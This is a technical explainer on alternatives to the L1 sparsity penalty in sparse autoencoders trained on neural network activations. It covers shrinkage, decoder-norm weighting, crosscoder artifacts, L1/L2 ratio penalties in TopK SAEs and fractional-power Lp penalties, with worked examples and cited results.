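# Alternatives to the L1 sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders trained on model activations

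## What the L1 penalty does in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, train SAEs on language models because individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which works because only a few of the concepts are present at any moment. If so, each activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions, and an SAE is a way to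 find them.

### The network and its loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder turns the resulting list of numbers f back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent (many papers say "feature"), and is zero or more on each input. Each latent has its own encoder weights and its own decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. There are usually far more latents than dimensions in x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 latents, training on 8 billion data points.

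With more directions than dimensions, endlessly many different sums reproduce x perfectly, so good reconstruction alone does not single out one of them. The demand that the sum be short is what narrows the choice. Hence a training loss with two terms, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in a general form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is the sparsity penalty, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts against the error. (Their version also leaves room for auxiliary terms, for instance to revive latents that have stopped firing.)

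The most direct choice for S is L0, the number of latents with an activation above zero, but gradient descent cannot minimise it. When an active latent moves from 0.80 to 0.79, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives no information about which latents to switch off. Exact search is also impractical, because minimising L0 directly is an NP-hard problem. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) gives these as the reasons why the field settled on L1, the sum of the activations. L1 is the standard convex substitute for L0, and its slope is one for every active latent, so the penalty always pushes active latents towards zero.

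Statisticians have used the same penalty in regression since the 1990s under the name Lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The name describes both effects of the penalty, but SAE researchers wanted only the selection.

### One latent, solved

The smallest possible case shows where the shrinkage comes from. Take a single latent whose decoder vector has length one, and an input that contains the latent's direction with a true coefficient a. The problem is to choose an activation f of at least zero that minimises

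(a − f)² + λ f

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the derivative is already positive at f = 0, so any activation at all makes the loss worse and the best choice is zero. Both cases fit in one line:

f = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty shrinks a true coefficient of 1 to 0.8, one of 3 to 2.8, and one of 0.15 to zero. Every latent that stays active shrinks by the same 0.2, so weaker activations shrink proportionally more, by 20% at a = 1 and under 7% at a = 3.

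At the correct value f = 1, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.4, so the loss is 0.4. At f = 0.8, the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, so the loss falls to 0.36. The reconstruction is now worse, and the code is no sparser because the latent is active in both cases. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example with λ = 1, where a true value of 1 comes out as one half. An SAE's systematic underestimation of latent activations, caused by a penalty that grows with their size, is called shrinkage.

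The factor of ½ in λ/2 is a convention. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so the deduction is λ. Averaging the squared error over the n dimensions of x, instead of summing it, makes the deduction nλ/2. Values of λ from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

The problem is that λ/2 is both the cut-off below which activations become zero and the amount subtracted from stronger ones. A cut-off is needed because decoder directions overlap, so a latent's pre-activation (the encoder's output before the ReLU) is often slightly positive even when the latent's concept is absent. If this noise reaches 0.5, removing it requires λ = 1, which also reduces a genuine activation of 3 to 2.5 and one of 1 to 0.5.

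A ReLU encoder has the same limitation. The formula max(0, a − λ/2) is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2, and such an encoder can ignore a pre-activation of 0.2 only by subtracting at least 0.2 from all the others as well. Larger encoder weights can correct for this at one activation strength, but not at every strength at once. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish two roles of the encoder, detecting which latents are active and estimating how strongly. The L1 penalty is needed for detection, but it makes the estimates less accurate.

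The one-latent formula stays exact with several active latents if their decoder vectors are at right angles, because the loss then splits into separate one-latent problems. Overlap between the vectors changes how much each latent loses. At λ = 0.4, two active latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5 lose about 0.13 each instead of 0.2, because their shortfalls point partly in the same direction and add up in the error. A real encoder also does not solve a fresh minimisation for every input. It approximates the solutions for all inputs with one matrix and one ReLU, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that when directions overlap strongly, the L1 solution changes too abruptly from input to input for such a shallow encoder to follow. The formula therefore gives only the direction and rough size of the bias, and the actual size has to be measured.

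The L1 penalty works only if the autoencoder can't lower it just by rescaling. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder vector halves its penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length one. The other common remedy is to weight each activation in the penalty by the norm of its decoder vector.

### Measuring shrinkage, sparsity and fidelity

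For shrinkage the most useful measure is the relative reconstruction bias γ, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced with the Gated SAE. It is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make them fit the data best, and it has a closed form:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over inputs. A γ of one means no bias, and a γ below one means shrinkage. If the latent of the worked example meets coefficients of 1 and 3 equally often, then γ = (0.8² + 2.8²) / (0.8 × 1 + 2.8 × 3), or about 0.92. As an average it hides the fact that the weak activations lost a fifth and the strong ones very little. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be simpler, but it exaggerates the problem: an SAE that misses part of its input produces shorter vectors even when nothing has shrunk.

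In that paper's experiments on a one-layer language model, γ was below one for ordinary L1 SAEs and fell further as λ increased. The pattern was the same on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that refitting the activations after training tended to raise them in L1 SAEs, as one would expect if the penalty had held them down.

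The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on an input, averaged over inputs. L0 is also the penalty one would ideally use in training. It counts all active latents equally, so a latent with an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one with an activation of 10.

For fidelity, papers report either the squared reconstruction error or the loss recovered, which asks how much of the language model's own performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activations. Write C for the model's average prediction loss in its normal state, C_SAE for the loss with reconstructions in place, and C_zero for the loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

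loss recovered = 1 − (C_SAE − C) / (C_zero − C)

For instance, if a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations replaced by zeros and 3.35 with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss recovered is 95%. This measure can make an SAE look better than it is because, as Gao and colleagues point out, replacing activations with zeros damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but by the measure they prefer, it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Small differences near the top of the loss-recovered scale can correspond to large differences in what the SAE has captured.

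A single L0 or error figure is weak evidence about a training method, because a smaller λ always gives better reconstruction with more active latents. Researchers therefore train many SAEs with different settings and plot the best reconstruction the method reaches at each L0. This curve is called the sparsity-fidelity frontier, and "method A beats method B" nearly always means that A reconstructs better than B at the same L0. A better frontier does not guarantee better latents. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible vector, but it would explain nothing.

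Two further metrics count dead latents and dense latents. A dead latent never or almost never fires. ReLU has zero slope on negative inputs, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on all the data receives no gradient and stays dead. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without an activation, while *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, counts the latents that never fire in its evaluation set. A dense latent fires on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses a threshold of 10% of tokens, and other work uses 1%. Dense latents matter here because they are often hard to tie to a specific concept.

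### What a better penalty would look like

A replacement for L1 should charge a latent for being active at all, charge it little or nothing extra for being strongly active, and still give a gradient that training can use. The one-latent problem turns the second of these demands into a number. Put any smooth penalty S(f) in place of f, set the derivative to zero, and the shortfall at a minimum above zero is

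a − f = (λ/2) × (slope of S at f)

So the penalty shrinks strong activations by λ/2 times its slope at large f. The table compares L1 with L0 and two of the proposed compromises, Lp and tanh penalties. Lp penalties raise each activation to a power p below one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, the tanh penalty has the form (A/B) tanh(Bf), where A sets its slope at zero and B sets how soon it levels off as f grows.

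| Penalty | Charge for activation f | Slope just above zero | Slope at f = 3 | Slope as f grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | f | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Lp with p = 0.5 | √f | grows without limit | 0.29 | falls slowly to 0 |
| tanh with A = B = 1 | tanh(f) | 1 | 0.01 | falls quickly to 0 |
| L0 | 1 if f > 0, otherwise 0 | 0, after a jump at zero | 0 | stays at 0 |

L1 fails in the last two columns. L0 is perfect in those columns but fails in the third, because its entire penalty comes from a jump at zero, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The Lp and tanh penalties have a slope near zero that fades at larger activations. However, a penalty that starts steep and flattens is concave, so they lose the convexity of L1, and even the one-latent problem can have a second, worse minimum where training gets stuck.

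Much of the best-known work changes the activation function instead of the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so k fixes L0 directly and the loss is reconstruction error alone. A Gated SAE decides which latents are active in one step and how strongly in another, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned positive threshold, outputs zero below it, and passes the pre-activation through unchanged above it. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds on an L0 penalty using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes another gradient in the backward pass where the true one is zero or undefined.

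Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have largely replaced the plain L1 SAE in practice. By January 2025, the training recipe published by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used learned thresholds. In its documentation for the training library SAELens, Decode Research calls JumpReLU state of the art but warns that it may be trickier to train. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses TopK specifically to avoid L1 shrinkage. But only TopK works without a penalty, and it forces every token to use the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. A Gated SAE still needs a penalty to keep its gate mostly closed, and a JumpReLU SAE needs one to push its thresholds up, so the choice of S remains open in both.

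## Scale-independent penalties: decoder-norm weighting and norm ratios

Rescaling can lower an L1 penalty almost to zero unless something controls the lengths of the decoder vectors. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so dividing a latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive factor divides its activation by the same factor. Multiplying the decoder vector by that factor then keeps the reconstruction unchanged. The table shows this for a latent that contributes 2 to the reconstruction, with λ = 0.4.

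| Activation f | Decoder norm | Contribution | L1 penalty (λf) | Weighted penalty (λf × decoder norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, the latent fires as often as before, but its L1 penalty is almost zero. Gradient descent can shrink the penalty on every latent in the same way, and the SAE then keeps a dense code with almost no L1 penalty.

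### Fixed and free decoder norms

The unit-norm constraint of Bricken and colleagues closes this loophole but complicates optimisation, because part of each gradient points along the decoder vector and would only change its length, which the constraint then resets. Bricken and colleagues therefore removed that part before passing the gradient to Adam, the usual optimiser, which bases its updates on running averages of past gradients. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, that this removal adds noise to Adam's averages and makes training less efficient.

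Fixed decoder norms are still common. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that they are a default in SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. The paper studies a further penalty on the squared weights. When every decoder vector has length one, the decoder's share of that penalty is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder.

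In its April 2024 update, Anthropic let the decoder norms vary and put them into the penalty instead:

S(f) = Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

Here d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, and f_i‖d_i‖ is the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Rescaling no longer changes the penalty, as the last column of the table shows, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty in the JumpReLU paper.

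Unconstrained decoder norms make raw activations hard to interpret, since an activation of 1 may mean a large contribution from one latent and a small one from another. Anthropic therefore folds each decoder norm into the encoder after training. For example, a latent might have encoder weights (0.3, 0.4), bias −0.1 and decoder vector (1.2, 1.6), which has norm 2. On the input (2, 1), its activation is 0.9 and it adds (1.08, 1.44) to the reconstruction. Folding multiplies the encoder weights and bias by 2, giving (0.6, 0.8) and −0.2, and divides the decoder vector by 2, giving (0.6, 0.8). The activation is now 1.8, and the contribution is still (1.08, 1.44).

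Folding turns any SAE with free decoder norms into one with unit norms that has the same reconstructions and the same penalty. The best achievable loss is therefore the same under both remedies, and if one works better in practice, the difference must come from the path that training takes.

The same weighting is useful in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty but still have to rank their latents. Suppose latent A has an activation of 3 and a decoder norm of 1, and latent B has an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 2. Ranking by raw activation puts A first, although B adds a vector of norm 4 to the reconstruction and A adds one of norm 3. He et al. rank by the product of activation and decoder norm instead, which lets them drop both the unit-norm constraint and the gradient pruning. Dead latents were so rare that they used no auxiliary loss to revive them. However, they also lowered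 k gradually over the first 10% of training, because some latents otherwise stayed inactive until halfway through, so the weighting is probably not the only reason dead latents were rare.

### Effects on dead latents and shrinkage

Anthropic reported that with the new recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead (inactive over 10 million samples) at the end of training. Training used neither resampling, which re-initialises dead latents, nor "ghost grads", an auxiliary loss that gives them a gradient. Anthropic scaled the method to several million latents without trouble, whereas the recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity* often produced higher loss, many dead latents or many near-duplicates at large sizes.

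How much of this is due to the penalty is unclear, because the recipe combined many choices:

- λ started at zero and rose to its full value over the first 5% of training.
- The encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, whose vectors had a small initial norm, typically around 0.1.
- A single constant rescaled the data so that activation vectors had an average length of √n, where n is their dimension. This lets the same λ mean roughly the same thing for different models.
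- The learning rate fell to zero over the last 20% of training, and the team clipped large gradients.

The team believed that the free norms and the weighted penalty were the most important change, but said it had not tested every decision by removing it. It chose changes mainly by whether they lowered the training loss by at least 1%, partly because L0 could be unstable between runs. The published figures include no matching runs of the old recipe, so they can't show whether the new one improved the sparsity-fidelity frontier. With the new recipe, on the MLP activations of a one-layer model with 131,072 latents, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced L0 from 100 to 20 and the share of loss recovered from 98.3% to 91.4%.

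Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though on Gated SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents for 8 billion tokens on the open language model Gemma 2 9B, at three kinds of site in each of three layers. One version used the original Gated loss, with a plain L1 penalty on the gate and unit-norm decoder vectors. The other used the weighted penalty and let the decoder norms vary, starting at 0.1. The two reached similar frontiers, much as the equivalence above suggests, but differed in dead latents, which they define as latents that fire on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. The original loss needed resampling and still left around 40% of latents dead at layer 20, while the weighted version trained without resampling.

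Both versions initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised λ gradually at the start of training, so these two parts of Anthropic's recipe were not enough by themselves to keep latents alive. But the weighted version changed more than the penalty. A Gated SAE has an auxiliary term that reconstructs the input from the gate's outputs. The original version prevents this term from updating the decoder, while the weighted version allows it. The result is good evidence that free norms with a weighted penalty train well, but weaker evidence that the weighting itself revives the latents.

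The weighting does nothing about shrinkage. Write g for the contribution f‖d‖, and the one-latent problem becomes

(a − g)² + λg

which is the original L1 problem with g in place of f. The solution is again g = max(0, a − λ/2). With λ = 0.4, a true coefficient of 3 and a decoder norm of 2, the activation settles at 1.4 and the contribution at 2.8, exactly the value that L1 gives with a unit-norm decoder. Closing the loophole leaves the charge for real size in place. Anthropic listed shrinkage among the things still to improve and suggested that correcting the activations after training might help. A Gated SAE with the weighted penalty avoids most of the problem, but only because its gate separates detection from strength. Anthropic's later tanh penalty keeps the weighting and applies the tanh to the product f‖d‖.

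### Latents with several decoder vectors

Decoder-norm weighting matters more when each latent has several decoder vectors, as in a crosscoder. A crosscoder is an SAE that takes the activations of two models as input, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has a single activation f but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat, which are used to reconstruct the activations of the two models. Researchers use crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning has changed. If a latent's d_base is close to zero, this suggests that its concept exists only in the chat model.

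Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that the penalty itself can produce such latents. The usual L1 crosscoder charges

f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Rescaling cannot reduce this penalty, but the penalty applies to each model's contribution separately. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.8 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model whenever it is present, with λ = 0.4 and squared error as before. The problem splits into two one-latent problems, and the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.2. The chat contribution falls to 0.6 and the base contribution to zero, so a concept that both models share looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this failure Complete Shrinkage.

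Stacking the two decoder vectors into one long vector and penalising its length, f√(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), would preserve the ratio between their contributions in this example. An ordinary SAE on the joined activations would apply the same penalty. Both contributions then shrink by 24%, to about 0.61 and 0.15, and their ratio stays at four to one. Minder and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients of the sum of norms, which push the smaller vector towards zero much faster. This bias is useful because it separates concepts that matter in only one model from shared ones, but it also affects concepts that are merely weaker in one of them.

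The sum of norms has a further problem, called Latent Decoupling. If a shared concept has activation 1 and both decoder norms equal 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of 2. Two separate latents, one with only a base vector and the other with only a chat vector, have a penalty of 1 each and reconstruct both models equally well. The total L1 penalty is therefore the same, although the two-latent version misrepresents the shared concept as a base-only concept and a chat-only concept. An L0 count would be lower for the shared latent (1 against 2), as would the stacked-norm penalty (about 1.41 against 2).

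To see how often this happens, the team trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that counted as chat-only because their base vector was at most a fifth as long as their chat vector. The team then checked each one with a test called Latent Scaling, which finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations and divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the concept really is absent from the base model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both.

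This test detects Complete Shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the base activations, because the missing concept ends up in that error. It detects Latent Decoupling when applied to the reconstruction, because other latents have supplied the concept there. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed at least one of the two checks. Their ratios on the error reached about 0.5, and their ratios on the reconstruction overlapped with those of latents known to be shared.

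For comparison, Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number kept per input, and it needs no sparsity penalty. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed both checks, with error ratios close to zero. The team found similar effects with Llama 3 models and in L1 crosscoders that another group had trained.

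They also tested whether the latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's next-token predictions. With all latents included, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well, closing 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response. Decoder norms identified the latents that mattered only in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the half that looked most chat-specific by norm closed 50% of the gap and the other half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK.

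So the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, but its decoder norms were a misleading guide to where that difference was. Because the experiment replaces the penalty with a selection rule, it doesn't separate the damage caused by L1 penalizing magnitude from the damage caused by adding the two norms. It also covers only one layer and one sparsity level for the main pair of models. The lesson for ordinary SAEs is that shrinkage can scale activations down and, where a latent makes a strong and a weak contribution, remove the weak one entirely.

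### The L1/L2 ratio

Decoder-norm weighting ignores only those rescalings that leave the reconstruction unchanged. A norm ratio also ignores real changes in overall strength. It divides the L1 norm by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations:

R(f) = ‖f‖₁ / ‖f‖₂

For f = (3, 1), the L1/L2 ratio is 4/√10, or about 1.26, and doubling both activations leaves it unchanged. If k latents are active with equal strength, the ratio is √k, so its square works as an effective number of active latents. For (3, 1) the square is 1.6, since the weaker latent counts for less than a full one. With only one active latent, the ratio is 1 at every strength, so it causes no shrinkage but also gives no gradient for switching the latent off.

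The gradient for an active latent is

∂R/∂f_i = (1 / ‖f‖₂) × (1 − f_i ‖f‖₁ / ‖f‖₂²)

The sign of the penalty's gradient with respect to f_i depends on whether f_i is above or below ‖f‖₂²/‖f‖₁, which is 10/4 = 2.5 for activations (3, 1). The gradient is about −0.06 for the 3 and +0.19 for the 1. Gradient descent therefore pushes the 3 up and the 1 down, whereas L1 would push both down equally.

The ratio penalty biases activations differently from L1. Suppose the true coefficients are 3 and 1 and the decoder vectors are orthogonal with unit length. L1 with λ = 0.4 shrinks the activations to 2.8 and 0.8. With a λ of about 1.8, the ratio penalty also shrinks the weaker activation to 0.8, but it raises the stronger one to about 3.05. For the same shrinkage of the weaker activation, the ratio penalty therefore keeps the stronger one much closer to its true value.

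The relative reconstruction bias γ can't detect that a ratio penalty R inflates strong latents and shrinks weak ones, because the two effects cancel in the average. R stays the same when all activations f are scaled by the same factor, so its gradient is always orthogonal to f. If the activations minimise the loss on each input, the reconstruction error is then orthogonal to the reconstruction, so E[‖x̂‖²] equals E[x̂ · x] and γ is exactly one. A γ of one is therefore much weaker evidence of unbiased activations under a ratio penalty than under L1. Strong and weak activations would have to be compared separately to see the bias.

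The cut-off also depends on the rest of the code. An inactive latent stays off if its true coefficient is below λ/(2‖f‖₂). With λ = 1.8, the cut-off is 0.3 when the only active latent has an activation of 3, but 0.09 when that activation is 10. Weak latents can therefore stay active on inputs with strong activations, while the same penalty would remove them on other inputs.

An SAE can also still lower the ratio without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking some activations and enlarging their decoder vectors, because the ratio is unchanged only if all activations scale together. For example, halving the second activation in (3, 1) and doubling its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction the same but lowers the ratio from 1.26 to 1.15. An SAE with this penalty therefore still needs unit-norm decoder vectors, or the ratio has to use f_i‖d_i‖ in place of f_i.

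### Norm penalties inside TopK SAEs

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds the ratio to TopK SAEs as a penalty. TopK already fixes L0, so the experiments test whether a penalty can improve the latents for a given number of active ones, not how well the ratio would work as the only source of sparsity. The ratio is applied to the activations after the ReLU but before the top k are selected. The paper separately tests an L1 penalty on the "off-support" activations, those that the selection discards. Because this penalty excludes the k activations used in the reconstruction, it doesn't directly shrink them.

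The team trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and unit-norm decoder vectors on the outputs of CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer (ViT). These three image models, two image datasets and three values of k (32, 64 and 128) gave 18 configurations, each trained with three random seeds. The team measured interpretability mainly with a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. For each configuration and penalty, they chose the λ with the highest score on validation data among those that kept reconstruction at least as good as the baseline's. The table gives results for ImageNet at k = 32. R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs, class purity is the average share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, and dead latents are those that never fire on the test set.

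| Image model | Added penalty | R² | Monosemanticity | Class purity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.220 | 22 |
| CLIP | off-support L1 | 0.774 | 0.526 | 0.278 | 22 |
| CLIP | L1/L2 ratio | 0.777 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 49 |
| SigLIP2 | none | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 177 |
| SigLIP2 | off-support L1 | 0.774 | 0.594 | 0.310 | 177 |
| SigLIP2 | L1/L2 ratio | 0.775 | 0.586 | 0.286 | 192 |
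| ViT | none | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0 |
| ViT | off-support L1 | 0.780 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0 |
| ViT | L1/L2 ratio | 0.800 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0 |

Across all 18 configurations, the off-support penalty raised the mean monosemanticity score by 0.008 to 0.128, and R² never fell by more than 0.001. The ratio gave smaller gains in monosemanticity, and practically none on SigLIP2 with ImageNet, but it improved R² in every configuration, by up to 0.024. Because the team selected λ for high monosemanticity, that score favours the penalised SAEs to some extent. Class purity is a better check because it uses human labels that played no part in the selection, and it also improved. These experiments used only image models, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to language models.

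The activations changed much as expected from the gradient of the ratio. In the CLIP SAE with k = 64, the ratio made the largest activation considerably stronger than in the baseline, and the rest fell off faster. The off-support penalty left the selected activations almost unchanged and suppressed only the discarded ones. By concentrating the signal in fewer latents, the ratio also made the SAEs less dependent on k. Only the SAEs with the ratio reconstructed better than the baseline when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer latents than in training. When they kept more, the error rose in the baseline but stayed roughly constant with either penalty.

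Both penalties can kill latents if applied to every latent. A latent that is never selected gets no gradient from the main reconstruction loss, so that loss can't counteract a penalty on it. Jacquier and colleagues therefore penalized only latents selected at least once in the current batch. In a single-seed comparison for CLIP on Open Images at k = 32, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 with the off-support penalty and from 45 to 801 with the ratio. Even with the restriction, the ratio tended to leave somewhat more dead latents than the baseline, while the off-support penalty often left fewer. For SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 64, there were 140 dead latents with the baseline, 254 with the ratio and 83 with the off-support penalty.

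In a final comparison, on Open Images at k = 64, the team tested the effect of also penalizing the activations used for reconstruction. They replaced the off-support penalty with an L1 penalty on both selected and discarded activations, still only for latents picked in the batch. As λ increased, R² fell far more steeply than with the off-support penalty, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower level.

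## Lp penalties with a fixed p below one

The L1/L2 ratio makes the push on each latent depend on all the others. An Lp penalty treats latents separately, as L1 does, but raises each activation to a fixed power p between zero and one:

S(f) = Σ f_i^p

At p = 1 this is L1. As p approaches zero, the charge for every positive activation approaches 1, so the sum approaches the L0 count. (Strictly, the Lp norm is the p-th root of this sum, but the penalty omits the root.) The slope for an active latent is

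p f^(p−1)

With p = ½, the penalty on an activation f is proportional to √f, which has slope 1/(2√f). The slope is 0.29 at an activation of 3, 1 at 0.25, 5 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the activation approaches zero. The slope of L1 is 1 everywhere, so at the same λ the square root penalty pushes activations above 0.25 towards zero less strongly than L1 does, and those below 0.25 more strongly. Each gradient step works like an L1 step in which every latent has its own λ, small for strong activations and large for weak ones.

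The square-root penalty also favours codes that concentrate activation in few latents. If two latents have identical decoder vectors, the L1 penalty is 2 whether one has an activation of 2 and the other 0, or both have an activation of 1. The square-root penalty is 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it discourages duplicates. Training can still lower the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors to compensate, so the SAE still needs either unit-norm decoder vectors or a penalty that multiplies each activation by its decoder norm before taking the square root.

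### The one-latent problem with a power penalty

The loss is now (a − f)² + λf^p, and setting its derivative to zero gives

a − f = (λp/2) f^(p−1)

For p = ½ and λ = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.1/√f. A true coefficient of 1 then becomes 0.894, and a true coefficient of 3 becomes 2.94. The shortfall shrinks from 0.106 to 0.058 as the coefficient grows, whereas L1 subtracts 0.2 from both coefficients.

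A point where the derivative is zero may not be the minimum, because f = 0 may give a lower loss. The loss at f = 0 is a², and the best activation stays at zero until a reaches about 0.513. There the two options tie at a loss of 0.263, and the best activation jumps from zero to about 0.342. *L1/2 Regularization* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2013), a study of the square-root penalty in signal recovery, gives the exact solution, with a cut-off of (∛54/4) λ^(2/3) and a jump to (λ/2)^(2/3). The second value is 2/3 of the first for every λ, so the weakest latents to survive lose a third of their true strength.

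According to *Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty* (2014), closed-form solutions exist for only a few powers, such as ½ and ⅔. Other powers need a numerical solution, but the height of the jump is always (λ(1 − p))^(1/(2−p)). The table gives the results for λ = 0.4.

| p | Cut-off for a | Activation just above the cut-off | Activation at a = 1 | Activation at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (L1) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.800 | 2.80 |
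| 0.7 | 0.424 | 0.196 | 0.853 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.342 | 0.894 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.586 | 0.503 | 0.948 | 2.98 |
| 0 (L0) | 0.632 | 0.632 | 1 | 3 |

Lowering p reduces shrinkage, but only L0 removes it. If coefficients of 1 and 3 are equally common, the relative reconstruction bias γ is about 0.97 with a square-root penalty (p = 0.5) and 0.92 with L1.

The same λ gives the two penalties very different cut-offs, so the table makes the square root's advantage look smaller than it is. To set noise of up to 0.5 to zero, L1 needs λ = 1 and takes 0.5 off every coefficient. The square root needs a λ of only about 0.385 and shrinks coefficients of 1 and 3 only to 0.90 and 2.94.

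### Local minima near zero

These figures apply if training finds the lowest point of the loss. With L1, the one-latent loss is convex, so every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. An Lp penalty with p below one is concave, and the loss can have a second minimum at zero, so training may settle in a minimum that isn't the lowest.

With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss (a − f)² + λ√f is 1 at f = 0, rises to 1.02 at f = 0.010, and then falls to its minimum of 0.39 at f = 0.894. Gradient descent reaches this minimum if it starts at f = 0.02. If it starts at 0.005, it goes to zero and stays there, even though the latent's concept is present at full strength. Under L1, the slope of the loss at zero is −1.6, so gradient descent reaches the nonzero minimum from any starting point.

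Zero is a local minimum for every value of a, because the penalty's slope is infinite there while the reconstruction term's slope is finite. But the trap is narrow for strong coefficients. At a = 3, it covers only activations below about 0.001. A lower p can make the trap wider and harder to escape. At a = 1 and p = 0.25, it extends to 0.019, and the loss has to rise by 0.11 to escape it, compared with 0.02 at p = 0.5.

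With several latents, the outcome can depend on which became active first. Suppose two latents have similar decoder vectors and the second fits the input slightly better. If only the first is active, shifting activation to the second initially raises the loss, so training can settle on the poorer fit. Under L1, the code can shift gradually from the first to the second.

Only limited guarantees exist for optimization with these penalties. Zeng and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm for the square-root penalty reaches a local minimum if λ is below a bound that depends on the weakest active coefficient and the overlap between the active directions. They consider it hardly possible to identify the global minimum. Their proof also assumes the directions are fixed, whereas an SAE learns its decoder vectors and encoder together.

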